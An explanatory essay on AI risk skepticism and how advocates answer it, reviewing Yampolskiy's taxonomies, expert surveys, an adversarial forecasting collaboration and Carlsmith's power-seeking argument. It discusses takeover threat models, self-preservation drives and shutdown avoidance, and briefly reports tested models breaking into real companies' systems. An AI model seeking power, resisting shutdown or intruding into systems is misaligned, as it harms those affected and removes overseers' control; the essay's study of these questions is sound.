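# Responding to AI risk skepticism: how advocates answer doubts about catastrophic AI, and whether it works

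## What AI risk skepticism is and how advocates began to answer it

AI risk skepticism is doubt that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to cause a catastrophe, or that the danger deserves priority now. Skeptics include some of the best-known researchers in the field, along with psychologists and journalists. Some think nobody will ever build a machine that outthinks people. Others expect such machines but think people will keep control of them, and others care more about the harm AI already does. Advocates argue in public that catastrophic risk from AI deserves to be taken seriously. For more than a decade, a few advocates have also written about where skepticism comes from and what might reduce it.

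### What advocates fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, though definitions differ. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, require performance at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to the system. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than any human in nearly all respects. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Sotala and Yampolskiy instead call a risk existential if it threatens extinction, and merely catastrophic if it would do serious damage worldwide and kill ten million people or more.

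Advocates describe two routes to disaster. In one, people gradually hand more and more decisions to AGI because it does most jobs better than they can, until it becomes very hard to replace even if it stops obeying. In the other, AI becomes far more capable in a short time, for instance through an "intelligence explosion", in which each system designs a smarter one.

On this view, either route requires only that the machine be indifferent to people, because a system with almost any goal does better if it has more resources and stays in operation, so a capable system will tend to seek both. This claim is called instrumental convergence, and many skeptics reject it.

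The dispute matters for policy because a mistake in either direction could do serious harm. Baum (2018), director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, pointed out that wrong ideas might lead someone to build a dangerous superintelligence, or stop people from building a safe one that could have prevented some other disaster. Current US policies and proposals differ widely. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), President Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI and has chosen a voluntary scheme in which developers let intelligence agencies screen their most advanced models before release. Advocates want much more. Shapira promoted a 14 November 2026 march for an AI treaty in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, an episode of his podcast *Doom Debates*, and in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity* he cited Bernie Sanders and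 Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Legislators who think superintelligence is impossible will see no point in that bill, while those who expect it to kill everyone will find voluntary screening far too weak.

### Skeptic, denier, AI safety skeptic

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supplied most of the vocabulary for describing doubters. His paper *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) defines three labels. An AI risk skeptic doubts or dismisses what he calls the scientific consensus of the AI safety community, and may question how likely the dangers are, how bad they would be, or whether safety research is worth the money. An AI risk denier "rejects any concern about AI-Risk", including risk from systems already in use. An AI safety skeptic accepts that the risk is real but doubts that anyone can build safe AI, in theory or at least in practice.

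Despite the name, an AI safety skeptic can be more alarmed than most advocates. Yampolskiy comes close to this position. He writes that the best we can hope to show for a very capable system is "some non-zero probability of safe behavior". Such a skeptic already accepts that the danger exists, so the open question is what to do about it.

The word "denier" is contested, for good reasons. Yampolskiy adapted his definition from the language of climate change denial, so that denial means doubt that "contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". But the consensus he describes exists mainly within the AI safety community, whose members chose their work because they take the risk seriously. Baum, who shares many of their concerns, wrote three years earlier that experts often have no consensus on which claims about superintelligence are false. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about future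 superintelligent systems is weaker, since nobody can test a system that does not exist, and that "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubts about them. He also says that most mainstream AI researchers were skeptics when the safety field began.

Yampolskiy's definition of a denier has also changed. In 2015 it meant critics of AI safety research. In 2021 it meant people who reject any concern at all, but a few paragraphs later he extends denial to those who "accept the science but fail to come to terms with it". Hardly any prominent skeptic fits the strict 2021 definition, because nearly all of them worry about something that AI does now, while the looser one covers most of the industry.

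Yampolskiy calls self-described skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings", and he discloses that he stands to gain if AI safety flourishes. Yet he explains their doubt largely by who they are: experts in the wrong field, people who have not read the literature, and people whose salaries depend on AI. Skeptics also question advocates' motives. The summary of *The death of humanity*, Messer's (2026) commentary for *Fortune*, reads, "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." These claims about people's backgrounds and motives don't show whether the risk is real.

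### From reassurance to "countermeasures"

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, convened a panel to consider where AI might lead. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who both later argued in public against worrying about superintelligence. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported its interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The members were skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One subgroup proposed outreach to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term problems.

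The panel's members agreed that more research would be valuable on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was. Their calm also had a good deal to do with how slowly AI was advancing in 2009. Horvitz and Selman noted that AI researchers openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. In later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist. Five years on, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work. The 2009 verdict is therefore decent evidence of what leading researchers thought about a slow-moving field, but poor evidence about the systems of 2026.

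Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, published online in December 2014, covers proposals for dealing with AGI risk, including regulation, confinement and doing nothing. They placed the skeptics of the day under the last of these. Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker thought AGI was a long way off. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called concern about it an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from more immediate threats. David Deutsch, a physicist, denied that superintelligence was possible, arguing that human minds are already universal reasoners and a computer could at best speed up the testing of theories. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied mildly to those who thought AGI too distant that people also study asteroid impacts, and that AGI within a century looked considerably more likely than a civilization-threatening impact. Yampolskiy later dated his first use of "AGI risk skepticism" to this paper,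 where the wording describes the 2009 panel.

The phrase "AI risk deniers" followed a year later, in a passage of Yampolskiy's (2015) *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* about AI that somebody makes dangerous on purpose. He wrote that critics of safety research like to point out that the feared behaviors are side effects of particular designs and may never appear. That objection doesn't apply to a person who deliberately builds a dangerous system. His argument is fair, and he used it again in 2021, but it answers only some of the doubts. Someone who thinks machines will never escape human control can accept it without changing their mind about that.

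Baum published two papers in 2018 that treated the spread of doubt as a subject for social science. The first considered how people might use skepticism about superintelligence for political ends, such as avoiding regulation of the AI industry or protecting research funding. Baum distinguished this politicized skepticism from intellectual skepticism, which aims at better understanding. In the second paper, summarized in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, Baum surveyed ways to prevent false claims from spreading and ways to correct them afterwards, and favored prevention.

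Baum tried to stay neutral on most open questions and was careful about which claims he called false. His standard example of a plain error was Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI. A survey had found 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's own university. Claims about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous are harder to check, and Baum said such claims need more basic research before anyone can treat them as misinformation.

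In a 2021 survey, Yampolskiy collected some three dozen objections, sorted them into six groups, and replied briefly to most of them. He followed these replies with a section headed "Countermeasures for AI Risk Skepticism".

He starts the section by putting the burden of proof on developers, who must show that their AI is safe, whatever it learns and however long it runs. He also has great faith in education, because he thinks it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. He reuses the 2009 panel's outreach plan, changing the scientists' "comfort" to their "position". He takes strategies against misinformation from Baum, including building expert consensus and warning people about misleading arguments in advance, as well as the advice that researchers and companies should not let doubt become a political tool. He draws on research on teaching about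 AI risk for rules on addressing a general audience. Speakers should let people think the question through, cite credible figures such as Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, compare AI with earlier technologies such as nuclear energy, and avoid lurid disaster scenarios and, in most settings, science fiction. In his conclusions, he adds the precautionary principle, under which society acts against a grave threat before anyone has proved it, and juries of scientists from other fields to weigh the evidence.

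In most of this, Yampolskiy assumes that the skeptic is wrong and looks for ways to persuade them. He does think that skeptics improved research in the early decades of AI by doubting predictions of quick success. But he says little about how to find out what a particular skeptic doubts, or how to state the advocate's own claim precisely. Advocates would seem to need to do both before trying any countermeasure.

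The successor survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), went further in the same direction. It sorted the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", and so presumed they were wrong before examining them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also promised to reveal the critics' motivations "implicitly", but later wrote that they could not in good faith comment on whether any skeptic's argument had an ulterior motive. Their definitions are more favorable to skeptics than their headings are. They define a denier as someone who dismisses the danger, and a skeptic as someone who recognizes that AI could do harm, doubts how much, and wants more research, a description that would also fit many advocates.

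Besides the surveys, some well-known researchers have written shorter replies that take the common objections one at a time. In one of these, Bengio (2024), one of the most prominent scientists in machine learning, gives a general response to what he calls "no worry" arguments: with stakes this high, people should want very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about.

### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

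Expectations about the speed of progress no longer divide the two sides as neatly as they did in 2009. Prakash Narayanan, a podcaster whom Shapira debated in November, expects AI to begin improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human. But he puts his p(doom), or probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at "literally zero" through 2050, because he expects competition and the need to pay for data centers to keep any one AI from taking control of the future. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable takeover overblown, and TVW quotes him as naming "capture and centralized control of AI" as the biggest danger. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and AI weapons while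 executives get rich. On the other side, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for years, holds that building it with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong". Bengio similarly worries that companies are racing to build machines with their own goals, without a reliable way to make those goals compatible with ours. Employees and leaders of the large AI companies have also voiced concern, in a year when models being tested broke into the systems of real companies.

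Pinker is still debating AI risk. In early October the blogger Scott Alexander, frustrated by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker replied in an open letter that in-person debates seemed confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. He listed his reasons for thinking AI might not be so dangerous and invited a reply in the same spirit. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed with him about debates, called his public writing on AI "dishonorable", and said he would respond out of obligation. On 23 November Pinker (2026) published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on intelligence, rationality and "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

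## Finding out what a skeptic doubts

An advocate should find out which claim a skeptic rejects before trying to answer. The podcaster Prakash Narayanan will agree that AI is advancing quickly, but evidence of this won't make him more worried, because he trusts competition to keep AI in check. An argument about competition would not persuade Deutsch, who denies that superintelligence is possible. Neither argument helps with someone who doubts that AI can have goals of its own.

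### Three ways to sort objections

The six categories in Yampolskiy's 2021 survey sort objections by subject. Someone who raises one of these objections may agree with the advocate about nearly everything else:

| Category | Example from Yampolskiy's list | What the objector may still believe |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Something else is more important | The risk is real |
| Technical | Self-preservation drives don't appear unless someone programs them in | Superintelligence is coming soon |
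| AI safety | Nobody can do safety research until there is a superintelligence to test | The danger is severe |
| Ethical | Let the smarter beings win | AI will replace humanity |
| Biased | Most AI researchers aren't worried | Nothing in particular about how AI works |
| Miscellaneous | Regulation will prevent problems | Unregulated AI would be deadly |

Yampolskiy's categories are useful for looking up a reply, but they group doubts that need different replies. Under ethics, he lists people who expect superintelligence to be kind because humans became less violent as they advanced intellectually. He also lists people like Hugo de Garis, who has argued that humanity should make room for superintelligent beings. An advocate can ask the optimists for evidence that intelligence brings benevolence. De Garis may already share the advocate's prediction but disagree that the outcome would be bad.

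In *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, sorts objections by how much the speaker concedes. People in denial say the problem isn't real. Those who deflect accept that it is real but say we shouldn't work on it, because it is unsolvable, other things matter more, or it is best not to mention it. Others offer an instant solution, such as putting the AI in a box or merging with the machines. These categories are useful in conversation because an advocate who hears "can't we just put it in a box?" can skip arguing that the problem is real and discuss whether a box would work.

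Russell's distinctions between skeptical arguments are fairer than the names he gives them. For example, "deflection" suggests that a person who would rather spend money on preventing pandemics is dodging the question, when they may have compared the two risks carefully. Russell does allow that some denials are substantial and that some quick fixes come close to identifying the true nature of the problem.

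Yampolskiy's "biased" category has a worse version of the same fault. Two of its six objections do describe biases: wishful thinking, and an aversion to anything that recalls *Terminator*. The rest are claims that could be true, and calling them biased gives advocates an excuse not to check them. Some developers say that safety work will slow them down and let careless rivals get ahead, and elsewhere in the paper Yampolskiy says that people in the industry "reasonably fear" this. Others point out that most AI researchers aren't worried. Yampolskiy replies that this misrepresents researchers' views and that reality isn't decided by vote. That is fair, but he himself defines skepticism as doubt about a consensus.

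In their 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy presume that skeptics are mistaken, and this leads them to misjudge both people and arguments. Under "Crux of Time Illusion" they criticize a remark from a 2019 conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, that AI will probably fail in smaller ways before it fails in ways that could cause extinction, so people will have a chance to learn. In a footnote they report that Shah puts the chance of things going well by default at 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that they don't, so he is hardly complacent. An advocate who treated him as the victim of an illusion would overlook that he is also working to make AI safe.

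They also quote an objection from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, that every doomsday scenario requires a long series of events and fails if any one of them doesn't happen. They answer, "This is incorrect", and point out that AI is already harmful. But Shermer's doubt is about multiplying probabilities. A scenario that needs five independent steps, each with a 50% chance, has about a 3% chance of happening. Present harms don't affect that calculation. An advocate who understood Shermer's objection could reply that the steps aren't independent, or that there are many routes to disaster.

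### Sorting without assuming the answer

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, avoid this problem by sorting the premises of an argument by type, without judging them. The types are definitions, claims about current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. In their September 2026 revision, they used large language models to extract arguments about AI from eight years of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests have included many prominent researchers, and to find where opposing arguments conflict.

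Their comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy shows well how to diagnose a disagreement. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable, so an advocate who told LeCun at length how terrible it would be would only repeat what he already believes. They also agree on what AI can do now. They differ on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and on whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from the failure of a bad one. If they settled the question of pace, four further disagreements would disappear. LeCun is also reassured that countermeasures have followed each new technology in the past, while Yampolskiy replies that an existential risk gives no second chance.

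Koçak and colleagues studied about 7,500 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk. They classified about 40% of the basic disagreements as being about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts, and 11% about values. They think evidence can settle disagreements about forecasts over time, and research can narrow those about causes, but disputes about definitions and values need translation or negotiation.

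The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the speakers are podcast guests, who may have other reasons they don't mention. About three quarters of the conclusions in the collection rest on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the models filled in. People left values unstated more often than any other kind of premise, so a conflict over values is easy to miss. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests that the extraction itself was reliable.

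Koçak and colleagues had to infer the unstated premises from transcripts, but an advocate talking with a skeptic can ask about them.

### Explaining doubt by who the doubter is

Yampolskiy also blames skepticism on a lack of expertise. He says some skeptics aren't experts at all, and he compares AI researchers who comment on safety to a cement expert asked where to put the emergency exits. He also blames salaries, and likens people in the industry to the tobacco companies that assured the public that cigarettes were safe. Other skeptics, he says, know only weak versions of the arguments, and members of skeptics' societies question everything by habit.

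All of these may be true of particular people, but advocates do poorly on the same tests. Yampolskiy complains that debates about AI safety include web developers and psychologists, yet he passes on advice to cite Stephen Hawking, a physicist, and Bill Gates, a software executive. Advocates who deny that knowing how to build AI makes someone an expert on its dangers must also accept that studying those dangers doesn't make them experts on how AI works. They also complain that skeptics haven't read the literature, but Yampolskiy names several arguments from a talk by the web developer Maciej Ceglowski, including one from emus, without explaining them. He calls them "so weak they are not worth describing" and leaves the answers to others.

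Advocates also have interests, and not only financial ones. A commenter on a forum popular with advocates observed that if AI safety people are right, they may be among the most important people in history. Some people may therefore accept the idea of superintelligence partly because it adds to their sense of self-worth. Yampolskiy, drawing on Baum, describes the opposite effect, in which some people reject the idea because it threatens their self-worth.

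A test that people on both sides fail can't show which side is right, but thinking about the causes of a skeptic's doubt can still suggest a useful question. An advocate who suspects that a skeptic has met only weak arguments can ask which argument the skeptic has in mind, and may find that neither of them believes it.

### What AI researchers say

In early 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers about the future of AI. Gates recruited most of them by cold email, paid them, and talked with each on Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes, using a rough script. The first 11 conversations appeared in full as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. Six of those 11 people had recently had papers accepted at major machine learning conferences. Gates chose the other five, who were generally more senior, as especially useful people to ask about safety, so the 11 aren't a random sample.

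The format is a sensible way to find out what people doubt. Gates presented standard arguments for existential risk and let the researchers react, so they could object to a particular step and explain why. Severin Field later used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the interviews, and turned the nine leading ones into survey statements.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. About 10% (111 people) replied. Two thirds of them were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The figures for each group are average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

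| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
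| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of answers. People who thought future AIs would be mere tools also tended to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. He calls this the "controllable tool" view. On the "uncontrollable agent" view, drives for self-preservation will emerge and researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

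But these are clusters of beliefs, and many people hold some from each. Since 77% thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least about a fifth must have thought both. The two views are compatible, but an advocate who heard only "the risks are overstated" might spend an hour arguing for a concern the other person already had.

Academics were nearly as ready as safety researchers to believe that self-preservation drives will emerge. The two groups differed much more on turning AIs off and on whether current methods lead to AGI. On these numbers, an advocate who assumes that a typical academic can't imagine an AI with drives is preparing for the wrong argument. The groups were small, however. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so that column probably represents seven people, and by the same arithmetic the industry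 column represents 14.

Field's respondents also answered some questions in their own words, and these answers are harder to interpret. When asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one person wrote, "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly." This person was presumably listing it as a mistake, though on its own the answer sounds like a skeptic's. Another wrote that large language models lack the reasoning to produce new knowledge, that intelligence and autonomy are independent of each other, and that the models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". An advocate who replied with an example of a model making a discovery would address only the doubt about reasoning.

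### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubt?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain AI safety terms, and those who knew them least tended to worry least. One term was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents familiar with it, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

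At least 37% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. His abstract wrongly says that only 21% had, and this is his best-known figure. That 21% is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the share who had heard of it could be well above 37%.

Teaching people these terms wouldn't necessarily make them worry, since people who already worry about AI go and read about it. The safety researchers in the survey, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded it, knew the terms and worried about the risk, so this handful of people could account for a fair part of the pattern.

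People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half of Field's respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the phrase "instrumental convergence". Familiarity with the phrase was only weakly correlated with skepticism, accounting for about 5% of the variation in how far people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. When Field gave respondents a short reading on AI risk, he found no clear change in their views.

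Assuming that a skeptic is unfamiliar with the arguments flatters the advocate, who can then start teaching without addressing the skeptic's reasons. If the skeptic already knows the literature, the advocate is left with no response.

### When both sides had eight weeks

If disagreement came mainly from ignorance or poor listening, it should shrink when well-informed people discuss the subject at length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a test of this. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, suggested by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy,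 and by others in the effective altruism movement.

Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that would be answered by 2030.

Hardly anyone changed their forecast much. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their forecasts changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both groups could summarize each other's arguments well. But one reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's arguments left out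 the point that group's own summary began with, that survival requires many things to go right.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute estimated how much closer the two sides would move, on average, if they learned the answer to a question like this. For the median pair of participants, the answer to one of the top questions would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%. The economic effects of AI made poor cruxes, even though people often argue about them.

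Questions about alignment research mattered most to the concerned participants, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. An advocate who brings up whatever would change their own mind may therefore fail to address the skeptic's doubts.

Both the skeptics and the concerned participants expected powerful AI. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The two groups also differed on how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

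The two groups disagree much less about the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over that period, including a collapse in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Someone classed as a skeptic here may still be fairly worried about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that skeptics and concerned participants differed in outlook as well as in their specific forecasts. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the harm that the arrival of humans did to large mammals on most continents. The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, an objection close to the one Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy dismissed. Another such argument won't do much to persuade them, but they said that demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would make them more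 concerned.

An earlier, larger tournament had much the same result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to persuade one another, and neither group materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the forecasts that had come due by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, which counts against skeptics who expected slow progress, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the specialists can't claim a better record.

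Adversarial collaborations in other fields seem to shift beliefs somewhat more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The AI project had only 22 participants, recruited because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how an ordinary conversation would go. But it suggests that an advocate can understand a skeptic well and still not persuade them.

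### What a low number leaves out

A skeptic who gives a very low p(doom) may have good evidence that catastrophe won't happen, or may just have seen no good evidence that it will. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

The brief uses two measures, Belief and Plausibility. In the standard mathematics, Belief is the weight of evidence supporting an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. Suppose two skeptics both give catastrophe a Belief of 0.05. The first puts 0.90 on the evidence against it, so its Plausibility is 0.10. The second puts only 0.15 on the evidence against it, so its Plausibility is 0.85 and most of the question is open. An advocate would have to challenge the first skeptic's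 evidence and offer evidence to the second, who has seen little either way.

### One remark, three doubts

Suppose an advocate mentions the risk of extinction and a colleague says, "That's science fiction." Yampolskiy lists this objection for future work without replying to it. A reply seems hard to write because the remark could express at least three doubts. The colleague may think nobody will build such a machine, or not for a very long time. They may expect the machine but think that only robots in films want things. Or they may accept that an AI could do harm on purpose, but find it absurd that people wouldn't notice and stop it.

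An advocate can tell these doubts apart by asking, "Suppose someone has built an AI that does better research than the best scientists. Which part of the story is still fiction?"

If the colleague says, "None of it, but nobody's going to build that," the doubt is about feasibility or timing, and the two can discuss how fast AI is improving. If the answer is "The part where it wants to kill us," they should discuss where an AI's goals would come from, and the advocate may need to add that indifference would be enough. If the answer is "The part where we all just stand there," the colleague is close to LeCun's position. The advocate then has to explain how a failure could get past everyone trying to stop it, and should be ready for the objection that the explanation has too many steps.

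## Defining terms and stating the claim precisely

Once an advocate knows what a skeptic doubts, they need to say exactly what they want the skeptic to believe. "AI could kill us all" is too vague to debate. Most people will agree that it could, since no law of physics forbids it, and anyone can deny it by taking "AI" to mean a chatbot. The advocate has to specify which system they mean, what it would do, by when, under what conditions, and how likely this is.

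*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy before the release of ChatGPT, defines its terms and gives the claim a date and a probability. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. In the outcome Carlsmith describes, they permanently take power from nearly all of humanity, which drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. The takeover must result from the systems' own objectives, so a dictator who seizes power with obedient AI doesn't count. Carlsmith chose 2070 as the date because he and many of his readers should live to see whether he was right. He put the probability of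 this outcome by then at about 5%, and a year later at more than 10%.

A skeptic can deny any part of this claim without denying the rest. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) lists several ways to do so in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Someone might doubt that anybody can build such systems by 2070, or that losing some kinds of power would be so bad. Someone might also accept that AI will replace humanity but deny that this is a catastrophe, perhaps because our successors would be wiser than us. Thorstad himself doubts that AI systems will seek power on anything like the necessary scale.

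### "Intelligence"

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, objects that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". A calculator, for example, is better than anyone at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

Kelly's objection works well against some advocates' forecasts, such as one in the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a popular introduction, that depends almost entirely on how far above the average human it places Einstein. The FAQ starts with a made-up scale on which rats score 10, chimps 30, average humans 100 and Einstein 200, and warns in capitals that IQ doesn't work like this. If computers gain two points a year, they need fifty years to get from the average human to Einstein. The FAQ then moves the average human to 98 and Einstein to 100, so the same progress takes one year. It defends the second scale on the grounds that evolution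 took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimps, but only about five million to get from chimps to humans. But nobody has shown that the relative difficulty of these steps will be the same for AI developers.

The objection that intelligence has many dimensions weakens Carlsmith's argument much less, since he barely uses the word "intelligence". He agrees that it has many dimensions, but says that houses do too, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. Readers who dislike the term can substitute a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. His argument requires only a system that beats the best humans at tasks that confer power, and that system could be worse than a child at many other things.

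In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed which tasks would be enough for an AI to take over. Soares thought that hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology and ways of manipulating human minds would easily be enough. Carlsmith said that without nanotechnology, biotechnology and more or less unlimited hacking, it gets harder to tell a story in which AI takes over. They still disagree, but people can investigate how much damage an AI could do by hacking, unlike the question of whether it is smarter than Einstein "overall".

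### "AGI"

Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research, because he wanted a concrete benchmark. He notes that earlier surveys got different answers depending on the definition they used. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey used a more demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

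A system that transformed chemistry but gave poor legal advice would count as AGI under Field's definition but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's. The reverse could be true of a system that beat nine in ten scientists, lawyers and accountants, but not the very best scientists. Field's definition is more relevant to someone who fears that AI will design weapons or better AI, and the institute's is more relevant to someone planning for unemployment.

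The word "every" in the institute's definition also matters, because a single occupation that AI can't do is enough to delay AGI. The institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, if it comes this century, but a skeptic can't infer from this that nobody will build a dangerous system before then.

A clear definition can also fail to address a skeptic's doubts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who think of AI as a fairly ordinary technology, give an example in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast, so an advocate who quoted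 it to them would be arguing for something they already accept. But they think the definition is so "watered down" that the forecast is of very little use to a government, since exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

### "AI risk"

Yampolskiy uses "AI risk" to mean both harms from present systems, including discrimination, loss of privacy and automated crime, and the possible destruction of humanity by superintelligence. This makes it easy to call a skeptic a denier, since he uses denial to mean doubting a consensus on AI risk. The evidence that AI systems have discriminated against people is strong, and hardly anyone disputes it. Under his broad definition, a person who doubts only the risk from superintelligence seems to be rejecting well-established evidence about AI risk.

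The broad term fits Michael Shermer poorly. Yampolskiy counts him among the skeptics, and Shermer doesn't think AI is an existential threat. But in a July 2024 article for Skeptic magazine, he says that AI isn't free of risk and recommends a Center for AI Safety document on four dangers that deserve discussion, including bioterrorism and rogue AI.

The broad term "AI risk" can mislead skeptics too. A company might announce that it takes AI risk seriously when it has only checked its hiring software for bias. An advocate who means extinction or permanent loss of control should say so.

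### How misaligned, and how much power?

"Misaligned" sounds like an all-or-nothing term. Torres (2017) comes close to treating it as one in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, which says that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from ours could cause human extinction, and that getting its values 90% right may be no better than dialing nine digits of a ten-digit phone number correctly.

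Thorstad points out that an AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned under the usual definitions, but it is hard to see why it would exterminate anyone. He thinks the argument works only if the system is misaligned in a much stronger sense. It might put far too little value on humans keeping power, or so much value on something else that it outweighs any harm to humans.

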